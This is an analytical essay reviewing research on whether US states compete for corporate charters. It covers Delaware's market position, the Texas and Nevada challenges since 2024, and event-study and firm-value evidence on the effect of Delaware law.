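Romano's study of more than 500 reincorporations from 1960 to 1982 suggests that companies value this kind of assurance. Nearly three-quarters of the moves came with a planned share offering, a programme of mergers or new takeover defences, and over 85% of those moves were to Delaware. Such plans often lead to lawsuits, so companies want to know in advance how a court will rule. California lawyers told Romano in the early 1980s that they recommended Delaware because they could give confident opinions about its law more easily than about California's.

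Peter Molk found a case in which the assurance seems to have weakened. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a business form that leaves most of its internal rules to a contract among the owners. A Delaware Supreme Court decision cast doubt on whether an LLC's managers owe the owners duties of loyalty and care when the contract doesn't mention them. The legislature soon wrote these default duties into statute. According to Kahan, Molk found that founders formed fewer new Delaware LLCs relative to ordinary Delaware corporations, and that the new statute did not reverse the decline. If founders had cared only about the rule, the statute should have brought them back. Molk concludes that the decision had damaged confidence in Delaware's commitment to responsive law. Comparing LLCs with corporations rules out causes that affected both, but some other change in the demand for LLCs could still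 explain the result. Kahan also doubts that we can learn much from it about public companies.

A larger gap in the commitment theory is that a state that depends on charter revenue has to please whoever decides whether companies leave, and that may be a manager or a controlling shareholder. Van Doren says Delaware's legislature passed SB 21, a 2025 statute on self-dealing, because it gave in to powerful founders who threatened to leave. The two-thirds rule did not prevent this. Scholars had assumed, according to Van Doren, that Delaware would never risk its revenue by making its law worse. But Delaware's dependence on that revenue would explain why it gave in at least as well as it explains the state's earlier reliability.

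### Do other states respond?

Romano also tested whether the link between revenue and good law holds outside Delaware. States that got a larger share of their tax revenue from franchise taxes were faster to adopt new corporate law provisions that reincorporating companies considered desirable, and the correlation was statistically significant. The study therefore measures how well states respond to companies, which is not quite the same as how well they protect shareholders.

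Kahan objects that the correlation can't show states innovating to raise money, because most of them had almost no money to gain. Many charged a low flat tax, and others taxed business done in the state regardless of where a company was chartered. Romano replies that even small sums influence legislatures.

The better reply probably comes from the 1980s. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* for approving a merger without properly informing themselves about the company's value. Insurance for directors was already becoming scarce and expensive, and companies worried that good candidates would refuse to serve. By 1987, 35 states had reduced directors' exposure to lawsuits. According to the official histories of several of these laws, their purpose was to stop local companies from moving to Delaware.

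Thirty-five states weakened a shareholder remedy in about two years, which a pessimist could call a race to the bottom. Indiana ended directors' liability for negligence outright, but Romano points out that most states followed Delaware, which let each company's shareholders decide whether to give it up. Shareholders then voted for the change by large majorities. The institutional investors that were campaigning against takeover defences in the same years never asked companies to reverse it.

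## The case that states hardly compete

Cary and Winter disagreed about where competition leads, but both assumed that many states compete. Kahan and Kamar questioned that assumption in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), arguing that no state except Delaware made a serious effort to attract public companies. Bebchuk and Hamdani agreed in *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk* (2002) but gave a different reason. If they are right, Delaware has something close to a monopoly, and its law is weak evidence of what vigorous competition would produce.

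### What a state could earn

The usual account is that states compete for franchise taxes. Kahan and Kamar worked out how much extra tax each state would collect each year if a hypothetical public company with $600 million in assets incorporated there instead of elsewhere. Some of their results were:

| State | Company does no business in the state | Company does some business there |
|---|---|---|
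| Delaware | $150,000 | $149,950 |
| Georgia | $5,000 | $0 |
| Virginia | $850 | $0 |
| Maryland | $100 | $0 |
| Nevada | $85 | $0 |
| New York | $4.50 | $0 |

Some states would gain no extra tax revenue from chartering a company that does business there, because the company pays the same tax wherever it has its charter. Georgia would have earned less than $9 million a year if it had chartered 2,000 public companies, about a fifth of the market. Nevada gained roughly $26,200 a year in total from its 250 or so public companies. It did not raise its yearly fee until 2003, after the article appeared.

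Six states charged large one-off fees. Each could have earned $8 million to $16 million a year from them if it had attracted a fifth of the companies going public. But a state starting to compete for charters would be unlikely to charge companies a large fee up front and almost nothing afterwards.

States might also compete for charters to bring work to local lawyers. Kahan and Kamar estimated that Delaware's position brought its lawyers an extra $227 million in revenue in 2001, about as much as one large Cleveland law firm earned. By their estimate, lawyers in a state with a fifth of all public companies would gain about $66 million in income, of which state and local governments would collect perhaps $6 million to $10 million in taxes. By comparison, Illinois and Chicago had just offered Boeing a $63 million tax break to move its headquarters.

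### What states did

A state that wanted Delaware's business would presumably copy its Court of Chancery. That court hears mostly corporate cases and publishes its opinions. It has no juries, and a commission nominates its judges on merit. No other state had a specialised business court until 1992, when New York set one up to reduce delays in commercial cases. Five more states had followed by 2002. All six kept juries for corporate disputes and gave their courts a broad mix of commercial cases, so judges had little chance to build expertise in corporate law.

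Even Nevada, which openly wanted charters, did not copy Delaware. Nevada's chief justice told legislators that Delaware "would be a poor example to follow". Nevada's business judges either rotated every two years or also took ordinary civil and criminal cases. Their power to hear suits against directors who lived elsewhere was also doubtful. In 1977, the US Supreme Court held that Delaware's courts lacked power over such directors. Thirteen days later, Delaware passed a law that treats anyone who becomes a director of a Delaware company as having agreed to be sued there. Nevada still had no such law in 2002.

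The history of takeover statutes also suggests that states hardly compete for charters. Thirty-seven states, mostly in the 1970s, passed early statutes that protected companies with local operations wherever they were chartered. A state that wanted charters would have protected only companies incorporated there. States adopted that design only after the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois statute in 1982, partly because it covered companies incorporated in other states.

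Romano also saw a sign of competition in how new corporate law provisions spread among the states. They spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as innovations do in competitive markets. Kahan and Kamar reply that laws on welfare, education and abortion have spread in the same pattern, though states don't compete for customers in those fields.

This evidence is strong on whether states tried to attract companies from elsewhere, but weaker on whether they tried to keep their own, as several did when they reduced directors' liability after *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. Kahan and Kamar accept that states will make such changes when they cost nothing and nobody objects, but they claim that states other than Delaware rarely go further.

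### Why nobody challenged Delaware

Delaware's profits make other states' inaction puzzling. Bebchuk and Hamdani put its franchise tax revenue for 2001 at about $600 million, or $3,000 for each household of four. The cost of serving companies had long been under 3% of franchise tax revenue. South Dakota, which has nearly as many people, could have cut its taxes by 61% with the same sum.

Delaware also faced less competition than its 58% market share suggests, because most other companies had stayed in their home states. Among companies that incorporated outside their home state, 85% chose Delaware and 4% chose Nevada, the runner-up.

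Bebchuk and Hamdani give an economic explanation for why states hardly compete. If South Dakota copied Delaware's statute and charged nothing, a company that moved there would save at most $150,000 a year and lose Delaware's courts and network benefits. South Dakota could build a specialist court and write better rules, but it would have to spend the money first, and the rules would have to please managers, who can block a move. Companies would take years to arrive, and Delaware could copy the rules in that time, leaving South Dakota with an expensive court and few cases. South Dakota would have been a "stalking horse", pushing Delaware to improve its law and earning nothing. Even if it won half the market, the two states would probably cut prices to compete, and the profits would shrink.

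The argument about price is weaker than the rest. Bebchuk and Hamdani compare the average yearly tax of companies on the New York Stock Exchange, $134,000, with the median value of a Delaware company, $133 million. But companies pay the tax every year, and a recent article by Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman suggests treating it as a perpetuity, a payment that never ends (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars*, 2026). At a discount rate of 8%, $134,000 a year is worth about $1.7 million today, or 1.3% of a company worth $133 million. A company of that size would probably pay less than the exchange average, but avoiding the tax could still matter. Kahan notes that companies outside Delaware often mention the tax as a reason for being incorporated elsewhere.

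Kahan and Kamar put more weight on politics. Unlike a business owner, a legislator who attracts companies to the state does not keep the profits. Most states would have to amend their constitutions to create a court like Delaware's. Plaintiffs' lawyers would defend the right to a jury, and the best candidates for judge would probably live in another state. Lawyers at small firms would have to learn a new code and gain little from it. Kahan thinks most small states have never seriously considered competing, or even hired a consultant to look into it.

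Bebchuk and Hamdani answer that Delaware's politicians have voters and lobbies too, so politics alone can't explain why they behave so differently from South Dakota's. That is fair, but Delaware has had its Court of Chancery since 1792, and keeping such a court takes less political effort than creating one. Kahan also objects that the economic explanation treats all companies as wanting the same law. A state can succeed by attracting a minority of companies if it offers something Delaware would not want to copy, as Nevada has done with its protection from lawsuits.

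The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the economic one is right, only a major upheaval should end Delaware's dominance, any challenger should be a small state that needs the money, and Delaware should quickly match whatever improvements companies like. If politics is the main obstacle, competition could begin or end whenever a state's politics change. The challenger might be a state with little revenue to gain, although Kahan also expected small jurisdictions to be more likely than large ones to compete.

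Either explanation weakens both sides of the older debate. If other states aren't competing, their corporate law reflects local lobbying, neglect or the habits of the local bar, and Delaware only has to offer better law than theirs. Its success would not show that its law is the best available for shareholders, and we could not blame competition for every rule that favours managers. The shareholder-rights indexes of Cheffins, Bank and Wells fit this view, since Delaware's scores followed much the same trend as those of Illinois and the model act. Kahan cautions that the indexes score default rules, which companies can often change. A score based only on mandatory rules might look different.

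### How much is the network worth?

The economic explanation relies heavily on network benefits, which Michael Klausner was the first to emphasise in this market. A new rival can't offer familiar law or a long record of judgments until many companies have moved there, and no company gains much by moving first.

Sarath Sanga tried to measure how much of Delaware's growth came from these benefits. In Kahan's account, Sanga starts from several sudden changes to Delaware law in 1985 and 1986. If companies respond at once to better law, the immediate jump in Delaware's market share reflects the quality of the law, and any later rise reflects network benefits, because each company that joins makes Delaware more attractive to the next. To use invented figures, if Delaware's share rose at once from 40% to 45% and then climbed to 60%, the law itself would account for 5 of the 20 percentage points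 and the network for 15. Sanga concluded that network benefits accounted for most of the actual increase.

Kahan raises two objections that work in opposite directions. Companies may have joined immediately because they expected others to follow, so part of the first jump could also be a network benefit. The later rise, however, may have had other causes. In 1989, for example, the Delaware Supreme Court's *Paramount v. Time* decision upheld a board's power to "just say no" to a takeover bid. The mix of home states among new companies may also have changed, and some states keep far more of their companies than others do. Eldar and Magnolfi offer another explanation, that growing institutional ownership and acquisitions drove Delaware's rise. Sanga's result makes it plausible that the network matters a great deal, but the exact share is uncertain.

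A large network effect would be a problem for Cary's followers, because familiar, predictable law mostly benefits shareholders. It would also mean that companies might stay in Delaware long after its rules had become worse than another state's.

### Choosing by habit

Other researchers doubt that founders compare states' laws at all. Robert Anderson studied the notices that private companies file with federal regulators when they raise money from investors. He found that the law firm a company used around the time of its founding was one of the most important influences on where it incorporated. Sophisticated firms with national practices tended to recommend Delaware, while firms that practised in a single state recommended that state. Anderson concluded that both sides of the debate over whether states race to the bottom or the top had focused on the wrong issue.

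Brian Broughman, Jesse Fried and Darian Ibrahim studied where start-ups with venture capital incorporate, and found no evidence that the quality of a state's courts or the flexibility of its law affected the choice. Investors seem to prefer law they already know. Start-ups with more investors from other states were more likely to choose Delaware, and start-ups were less likely to choose it if their investors had previously backed a company incorporated in the start-up's home state.

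Lawyers also have a financial reason for their advice. Bebchuk and Hamdani point out that a local firm may have to share its fees with Delaware counsel if its client incorporates there. But both studies covered private companies, which may reconsider before going public, when underwriters and their lawyers also advise them. Robert Daines found that the law firm still made a difference at that stage. We can't tell from this whether lawyers steered their clients or whether companies that wanted Delaware hired national firms.

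Bebchuk and Hamdani suggest that Delaware's rising share may owe more to companies' weakening habit of incorporating at home than to any improvement in Delaware's law. Among companies that went public before 1991, 63% had incorporated outside their home state, compared with 75% of those that went public from 1996 to 2000.

### Texas and Nevada since 2024

In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled a pay package for Elon Musk that Tesla had valued at $56 billion. Tesla moved its charter to Texas that June. Since then, Texas and Nevada have competed for companies more openly than any of Delaware's rivals had when the 2002 articles appeared.

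Texas had already created a business court, which opened in September 2024 with five of its planned eleven divisions. According to *Is “DExit” real?* by Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers, its judges must have at least ten years' experience of complex business law, and it hears disputes about companies' internal governance, among other business cases. Appeals go to a new statewide court. In the first year parties filed 192 cases, and the judges issued 42 written opinions. This is a more serious effort than the courts of 2002, though it still allows jury trials. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, thought in July 2025 that juries had made Texas less attractive to companies, and reported that experts expected a version of the court without juries within a year or two.

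The legislature added two statutes in 2025. One of them, SB 29, in force since May 14, made the business judgment rule part of the state's written law. Under this rule, courts presume that directors acted honestly and on proper information. SB 29 also lets companies rule out juries in disputes over their internal affairs and limits shareholders' access to directors' emails and texts. A listed company can now set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, that shareholders must own before they sue directors on its behalf. Tesla was worth about $580 billion when it moved, so a 3% threshold would have required a stake of more than $17 billion.

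SB 1057, in force since September 1, 2025, lets companies restrict shareholder proposals, which ask all shareholders to vote on some matter of company policy. A company can require the proposer to own 3% of the shares or $1 million worth, and to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. The rule doesn't cover nominations of directors.

Nevada has widened its legal protection for managers and now lets companies require that a judge rather than a jury decide internal disputes. Its legislature has also approved a plan for a dedicated business court with appointed judges, but the plan needs further approval, starting in the 2027 session.

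Delaware responded much as Bebchuk and Hamdani would have expected. In the Musk ruling, the court had treated Musk, who held 21.9% of Tesla's shares, as controlling the decision on his pay. SB 21, passed in March 2025, set a minimum stake of about one-third for anyone to count as a controlling shareholder, and gave companies clearer ways to protect deals with insiders from challenge.

### How many companies left?

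*DExit Trends*, by the consulting firm Analysis Group, counts moves by public companies worth at least $250 million. From January 2024 to July 1, 2026, 33 of them left Delaware and five moved in. Analysis Group gives the net loss as 27, although its counts imply 28. In 2022 and 2023, Delaware had a net gain of four such companies.

Companies are leaving Delaware faster. Twelve of the 33 departures came in the first half of 2026, compared with about five in an average half-year before that. Seven of the twelve companies, including Dell, went to Texas and five to Nevada. Nevada had been the more common choice in the first half of 2025, when ISS counted 18 proposals to leave Delaware, twelve of them for Nevada and only one for Texas. ISS also counted ten proposals to move into Delaware, three of them from companies in Nevada. ExxonMobil moved to Texas in July 2026, but it came from New Jersey,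 not Delaware.

These departures are still few. In mid-2025, ISS found that 62.5% of the companies in its coverage were incorporated in Delaware, 5.3% in Nevada and 1.1% in Texas. If Delaware has a similar share of large companies, about 1.5% of its large companies left in two and a half years. The companies that left are also unusual, since many have a founder or other shareholder with a large block of votes.

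New companies are a better sign of where the market is heading because they don't have to undo an earlier choice. By Analysis Group's count, Delaware's share of companies going public was over 80% from 2022 to 2024, fell to 77% in 2025, and rose to 87% in the first half of 2026. Edwards and Chatman put the 2025 figure at 61.8%. Analysis Group leaves out companies worth less than $250 million and shell companies formed to buy other businesses, which may explain some of the difference.

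Delaware's share by market value was 7% in the first half of 2026. Almost all of the gap between that figure and its share by number comes from SpaceX, which went public as a Texas company at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Four of the five largest companies to go public in those months chose Delaware. The share by number is therefore a better guide to what founders and their lawyers usually do. It also matters more for Delaware's budget, because the state caps its franchise tax and would have collected little more from SpaceX than from a far smaller company.

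The share by number is high even though the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz left Delaware for Nevada in July 2025 and urged the companies it backs to consider doing the same. Such a campaign could change the default choice quickly if founders follow the advice of investors and lawyers, but it had not done so among large new companies by mid-2026.

### Will Texas law stay as it is?

Texas is a surprising challenger to Delaware because Bebchuk and Hamdani expected large states to care little about charter revenue. Texas doesn't report that revenue separately, according to Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a column by Justin Fox. This supports the political explanation, which is that Republican leaders wanted the state to be a home for business and several prominent executives were angry with Delaware.

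The same politics can change direction. In November 2026 the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, and voters replaced all three of Abbott's appointees on the appeals court that reviews the business court's decisions. That summer Abbott had reappointed the ten business court judges to two-year terms, so Hinojosa will choose the judges for the next terms in 2028. Democrats also won the state House, but Republicans kept the Senate, so repealing SB 29 or SB 1057 would need support from both parties.

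Fox expects the result to strengthen Delaware, which got 26.6% of its net revenue in the last fiscal year from companies and similar businesses chartered there. Texas has no comparable stake in keeping companies happy. Fox doesn't expect the new officials to drive companies away, but thinks their priorities will differ from those of the Republicans who wrote the recent laws. Any early change would probably come from the appeals court. SB 29 is new, ISS found some of the language in that year's Texas legislation unclear, and the new judges will have few precedents to help them interpret it.

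## What share prices and company values show

Investors' valuations of a company should reflect the corporate law that governs it. If Delaware law serves shareholders better than other states' law, a company's shares should rise when it announces a move to Delaware, and Delaware companies should be worth more than similar companies elsewhere. If Delaware law favours managers, we would expect the opposite. Researchers have tested these predictions for more than forty years. Most reported effects are small, and their direction often depends on the companies and years studied.

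### Share prices when companies move

*Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2002) reviews eight event studies of reincorporation, mostly of moves to Delaware. The two earliest used methods that researchers later considered unreliable. One of them measured returns over the two years before each move, when many other things could have affected the share price. The other six used more standard methods. In chronological order, they are by Romano; Pamela Peterson; Michael Bradley and Cindy Schipani; Jeffry Netter and Annette Poulsen; Jianghong Wang; and Randall Heron and Wilbur Lewellen.

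| Study | Companies | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Romano (1985) | 150 | +4.18% |
| Peterson (1988) | 30 | +0.27% |
| Bradley and Schipani (1989) | 32 | +1.04% |
| Netter and Poulsen (1989) | 36 | +0.93% |
| Wang (1995) | 145 | +0.97% |
| Heron and Lewellen (1998) | 294 | −0.15% |

The 687 companies gained 1.16% on average, and Bebchuk and colleagues accept about 1% as a fair summary. But Romano's result accounts for most of that average. The other five studies together come to only about 0.3%, and Heron and Lewellen, who had the largest sample, found no statistically significant effect.

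Even a gain of 1% may have little to do with the law. Of Romano's 150 companies, 63 were also pursuing a programme of acquisitions, which investors tend to welcome. Boards also choose when to ask shareholders for a vote, and they are likely to ask when business is going well. Several of the studies found that most of the unusual gains came well before the announcement, which fits that explanation. Heron and Lewellen left out companies that had announced other important news at the same time, such as a higher dividend, which may be why they found no gain.

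Share prices are also hard to interpret when a company says it is moving its legal home to protect itself from a takeover bid. Investors learn which law will govern the company, but also that its managers think a bid is likely. Because bids usually raise share prices, the price could hold steady that day even if investors disliked the new law.

Romano and Sanjai Bhagat argue that other news can't explain the gains. Romano had sorted the companies by their reason for moving (acquisitions, takeover defences or something else) and found no statistically significant difference in returns between the groups. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that the sorting was imprecise and relied partly on facts that investors didn't have at the time, such as acquisitions made a year later. Later studies did find differences. In Peterson's study, companies lost 0.16% when they moved for defensive reasons and gained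 0.65% otherwise. Heron and Lewellen found significant losses among companies that moved for takeover defences, and gains among those that moved to limit directors' liability. Those gains are hard for pessimists to explain, because limiting liability weakens a shareholder remedy.

Shareholders must approve a move, so a board has little reason to propose one that investors will recognise as harmful. This biases event studies in a way that better measurement would not fix. Suppose ten boards would each like to move to a state that protects managers. Four of the moves would raise the company's value by 1%, and six would lower it by 3%. If the boards can predict how shareholders will vote, they will propose only the four. An event study would then report an average gain of 1%, even though every board chose its destination for its own protection. The pessimists' "crawl upwards" would produce the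 same result. The study would also miss every board that stayed in a protective state when its shareholders would have preferred to leave.

The event studies are therefore evidence against the simplest version of Cary's claim, that shareholders clearly lose when their companies move to Delaware, but only weak evidence against Bebchuk's narrower claim.

### The Delaware premium comes and goes

Most companies never reincorporate after going public, so event studies can't measure what Delaware law is worth to them. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Daines, 2001) used Tobin's q to compare Delaware companies with similar companies elsewhere, in a sample of 4,481 public companies from 1981 to 1996. *The Irrelevance of Delaware Corporate Law* (Rhee, 2023) reports an average q of 1.73 for Delaware companies and 1.65 for the rest, with medians of 1.31 and 1.28. After adjusting for size, industry,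 profitability and other features, Daines estimated that Delaware companies were worth 1% to 5% more.

Delaware companies in the sample were also more likely to receive takeover bids. Daines thought this explained part of the premium, because investors would pay more for a company if its state's law made a profitable bid more likely. But the comparison combined friendly and hostile bids, and takeover law matters mainly for hostile ones. Subramanian found no difference in how often Delaware and other companies received hostile bids.

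A more serious difficulty is that the premium changed too quickly for the law to be a likely cause. Bebchuk and colleagues point out that it fell from 12% in 1986 to 5% in 1987, when it was no longer statistically significant, and rose from 4% in 1991 to 12% in 1992. Delaware made no legal change in those years that could plausibly explain these swings. But investors often change their minds about whole types of company, such as fast-growing ones. If Delaware had more companies of one such type, its premium would rise and fall with investors' opinion of that type.

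If moving to Delaware added 5% to a company's value, it would also be unclear why any company stayed elsewhere. Bebchuk and colleagues infer that companies that stay away must differ from those that choose Delaware, and that these differences could account for the gap in value. For example, ambitious managers might hire national law firms, which tend to recommend Delaware. When Bebchuk and Cohen used standard financial data to predict which companies would incorporate in Delaware, they could explain only 13% of the variation.

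Daines anticipated the objection and found that the premium remained among mature companies alone, and after adjusting for the prestige of the bank that handled each company's IPO. These checks help, but they can't explain why two companies of the same age, with equally prestigious banks, chose different states.

Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* repeated the exercise for 1991 to 2002, with some improvements to the method. Delaware companies were worth about 3% more than other companies from 1991 to 1993, about 2% more from 1994 to 1996, and no more after that. Jere Francis and Michael Yu, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?*, add that Subramanian found the early premium only among small companies; larger companies had no premium in any year.

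Subramanian suggested that the premium ended because three Delaware companies had fended off hostile bidders, which made investors notice how far Delaware let a board "just say no". Bebchuk and colleagues doubt that this could remove 2% of value from one year to the next, since Delaware law had largely settled the point several years earlier. Their doubt is reasonable, but it leaves the premium's disappearance without a good explanation.

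Other results vary just as much. Bebchuk and Cohen found no Delaware premium at the end of 1999. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, who studied mainly large companies, found that Delaware companies were worth less on average during the 1990s. Barzuza and Smith later found that Delaware companies were worth more than Nevada's, while a study by Kate Litvak, which Eldar cites, found the opposite. If Delaware law had a large and steady effect on value, these researchers should have agreed at least on its direction.

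### Companies with a controlling shareholder

Edward Fox studied companies with a controlling shareholder to separate the value of Delaware's courts from the effect of its takeover law. Takeover law hardly matters to these companies because nobody can take them over against the wishes of the shareholder who controls the vote. But their other shareholders have a great need for protection against self-dealing, since the controlling shareholder may be tempted to take value from them. If Delaware's expert judges and long record of decisions are worth something to investors, the benefit should appear in these companies.

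*Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes Fox's data on about 1,500 large companies with a single class of shares and a few hundred with two classes, from 1996 to 2001. Delaware companies with a controlling shareholder were worth about 4% less than similar companies elsewhere, but the estimate is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with a premium of up to 2.3%. Delaware companies with widely spread ownership were worth about 3% more, which fits poorly with Subramanian's finding that the premium had disappeared after 1996.

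One possible explanation is that Delaware's courts attract expensive lawsuits, which burden controlled companies most. Fox also considers an explanation more favourable to Delaware, in which a controlling shareholder with a doubtful reputation might choose the state to reassure investors, while one with a good reputation would not need to. Delaware would then attract weaker companies, and its law could be raising their value even if investors still valued them below other companies. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the same companies would have been worth in another state.

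Most studies compare Delaware companies with all others, including the many that stayed in their home state. Francis and Yu split the others into companies incorporated in their home state and companies incorporated in another outside state. For 1990 to 2006, they estimated the return that investors required from each company, given its share price and forecast earnings. A lower required return means that investors will pay more for the same earnings. Required returns were lowest for companies incorporated in their home state. They were higher for companies incorporated in Delaware or another outside state, with no significant difference between those two groups.

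This suggests that part of what researchers call the Delaware effect may be a difference between companies that incorporate in their home state and companies that don't. The home-state companies were smaller and less risky, and CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that Francis and Yu could not completely rule out selection. Anne Anderson, Jill Brown and Parveen Gupta found that Delaware companies had a higher q over a 16-year period. But according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect*, the effect became negative when they adjusted for fixed differences in the data and added companies incorporated abroad that trade in the United States.

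### Mergers as a test of Delaware law

Anderson and Manns (2015), in *The Delaware Delusion*, tried to avoid the weaknesses of both methods. Their design relies on the fact that when two companies from different states merge, the target's business comes under the acquirer's corporate law. The merger has the effect of a reincorporation, though the companies agreed to it for other reasons. Mergers also move businesses out of Delaware about as often as into it, whereas ordinary reincorporations had mostly gone one way. The test had four steps:

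1. Anderson and Manns collected mergers between listed companies announced from 2001 to 2011. They left out hostile bids, bankrupt companies and targets worth less than $250 million, among others, which left 635 deals.
2. They measured the abnormal return of the two companies together over the three days around the announcement. If the target is a quarter of the combined value and gains 40%, while the acquirer loses 10%, the combined return is 2.5%. Looking at only one company would be misleading, because the price of the deal determines how the two sets of shareholders divide any gain.
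3. They sorted the deals by whether the target's business moved into Delaware, moved out of it, or did neither.
4. They compared the groups, after adjusting for the companies' size, the industry, the legal form of the merger and whether the acquirer paid in cash or shares. Cash deals tend to produce much higher returns.

If Delaware law adds value, mergers into Delaware should do best and mergers out of it worst, with mergers between two Delaware companies or two companies from elsewhere falling in between. When one Delaware company buys another, for instance, investors may be relieved that the target did not go to a buyer from elsewhere.

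| Target's business | Deals | Predicted rank if Delaware law adds value | Estimated return compared with moves out of Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves into Delaware | 113 | Highest | −0.20 percentage points |
| Stays in Delaware | 257 | Second | −0.94 percentage points |
| Stays outside Delaware | 125 | Third | −0.35 percentage points |
| Moves out of Delaware | 140 | Lowest | Baseline |

The group expected to do worst did slightly better than the rest, but no difference was statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.5% to a gain of about 1.1% for moves into Delaware compared with moves out.

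Those limits are looser than they look because they apply to the combined value of both companies, and only the target changes its law. Suppose the target makes up a tenth of the combined value and Delaware law adds 5% to a company's value. A move into Delaware would add 0.5% to the combined value and a move out would subtract about the same, so the two groups would differ by roughly 1%, which is within the range the test allows. Anderson and Manns recognise that small targets make an effect harder to detect. When they kept only deals in which the target was more than a tenth of the combined value, the estimate for Delaware became more negative. This makes a large hidden benefit unlikely, though the smaller sample makes the estimate less precise.

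The companies in the sample may also be unusual, because their managers had agreed to sell, and perhaps managers who are willing to give up their jobs need less legal supervision. Anderson and Manns conclude that Delaware owes its position to lawyers, who recommend the law they know and assume that investors value it. The studies of how start-ups choose their state are consistent with this conclusion, but the merger results don't test it directly. They show only that investors did not seem to care much which state's law the target's business ended up under.

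### Is Delaware law irrelevant?

Rhee goes further, arguing that differences between states' corporate laws are irrelevant to company value. The study covers public companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, from 2015 to 2019. About a third of them have charters from states other than Delaware, including Apple, Microsoft and Costco.

Analysts seldom use Tobin's q to value companies, so Rhee used six ratios that they do use. Four compare the value of the whole business, including its debt, with its assets, revenue or one of two measures of operating profit. The other two compare the value of its shares with its book equity or net earnings. Delaware companies had no premium on these measures, and their share prices performed no better over the five years.

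Rhee also argues that investors don't act as if moving to Delaware raises a company's value. If a move reliably added even 1%, a hedge fund could buy shares in companies incorporated elsewhere, press them to move and collect the gain. Funds pursue much smaller profits, yet shareholder activists don't campaign for moves to Delaware, and analysts don't recommend shares on that basis.

This is good evidence against a large premium that everyone knows about. It is weaker evidence against a small or uncertain one, because a board that likes its present law can refuse to propose the move. Rhee also argues that a 1% gain is implausible because it would be large compared with the market's long-term return of about 11% a year. That comparison doesn't work well, because a company gains from a change of law only once, while the market return comes every year.

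Rhee calls the valuation results conclusive, which is too strong. Subramanian had already found no premium among larger companies, so finding none in the Fortune 500 is weak evidence about small ones. Comparing group averages also has the same selection problem even when it finds no difference. If weaker companies tended to choose Delaware, the two groups could look equal even if its law had a real benefit.

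### Why a premium would not settle the argument

Even if researchers established that Delaware law makes companies more valuable, Bebchuk and colleagues argue, nothing would follow about whether competition works. Many optimists have treated such a finding as proof that it does. Bebchuk and colleagues themselves think it reasonable to assume that Delaware incorporation helps investors a little on average.

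In a hypothetical example, a company would be worth $100 million if states wrote corporate law without competing for charters. Competition leads every state to let managers block takeovers, which lowers the company's value to $97 million. Delaware's courts and network benefits then add $1 million if the company is incorporated there. A researcher who compared Delaware companies with others would find a premium of about 1%. Competition would still have cost shareholders $2 million if the company was incorporated in Delaware and $3 million if it was incorporated elsewhere.

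Existing state laws should therefore be compared with laws the states could have adopted. State corporate codes resemble one another closely, so comparing them reveals little about the alternatives. Britain's takeover code, for example, bars managers from using defensive tactics against a genuine bid unless shareholders approve. In 2002, Bebchuk and colleagues noted that no American state had offered companies such a rule, so researchers could not estimate its value by comparing Delaware with Ohio.

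Kahan points out, however, that if competition works well, researchers should not find a large premium. Companies that would gain a lot from Delaware law would already have moved there, leaving mostly those with little to gain, and other states would have copied whatever made the law valuable.

The presence or absence of a premium therefore does not by itself show whether charter competition is a race to the top or to the bottom. In a passage Rhee quotes, Kahan calls the evidence "almost necessarily inconclusive".

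### Recent moves to Texas and Nevada

Until recently, researchers had little price evidence on moves to Delaware's rivals. In 2017 Eldar knew of no event study that had found that moving to Nevada affected a company's share price. The only test cited was Kobayashi and Ribstein's study of a single company, which found no material reaction.

The Corporate Governance Initiative at Southern Methodist University in Dallas tracks companies that have proposed a change of state since Tesla's move in June 2024. Its *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) covers 49 companies as of April 30, 2026, and measures the reaction to 47 announcements. It excludes the other two companies, one because its move was part of a merger into another company on the list, and one because it had not been public long enough.

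The average abnormal return on announcement day was −0.22%. Shares rose at 22 companies and fell at 25, and no single company's reaction was statistically significant. Weighting the companies by market value gave almost the same average. For the 31 companies that had already voted or completed their move, the average return on the day of the outcome was +0.16%, also indistinguishable from zero.

*Methodology* (2026), from the SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative, describes a separate test of ExxonMobil. The researchers compared its shares with a portfolio of other energy companies, mostly Chevron, that had closely tracked them over the previous year. On March 10, 2026, when ExxonMobil announced its plan to move to Texas, its shares beat the portfolio by 0.02 percentage points. The gap was larger on 92 of 100 randomly chosen earlier days. But because the test covers only one company, the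 data are still consistent with an effect of 1.5% in either direction.

The larger sample is still too small to reliably detect the effects that studies of corporate governance typically find, which the researchers put at 0.2% to 0.5%. Abnormal returns varied so much from company to company that the test could reliably detect only an average effect of about 1.1% or more. With the same variation, the researchers would need roughly 250 announcements to detect an effect of 0.5%.

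The figures are also provisional because the researchers had not yet checked 30 of the 49 announcement dates against official filings. In a sample this small, a wrong date can noticeably change the average. The researchers first recorded a 37% fall for Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, but the company had announced a discounted share sale that day. Its shares fell 2.6% on the day it filed its plan to move. With the original dates, the average for the whole sample was −1.37%.

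The separate averages for Texas and Nevada are inconsistent with the corrected overall average of −0.22%. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative reports −1.11% for 19 companies moving to Texas and −1.66% for 25 moving to Nevada, so the remaining three companies would have had to gain more than 17% on average. The two state averages do fit the old overall average of −1.37%, so the researchers probably forgot to update them. Another of their tables, which divides companies by whether they have a confirmed controlling shareholder, implies averages of about −1.0% for Texas and +0.4% for Nevada. These fit the corrected overall average, but the difference between the two states could be due to chance.

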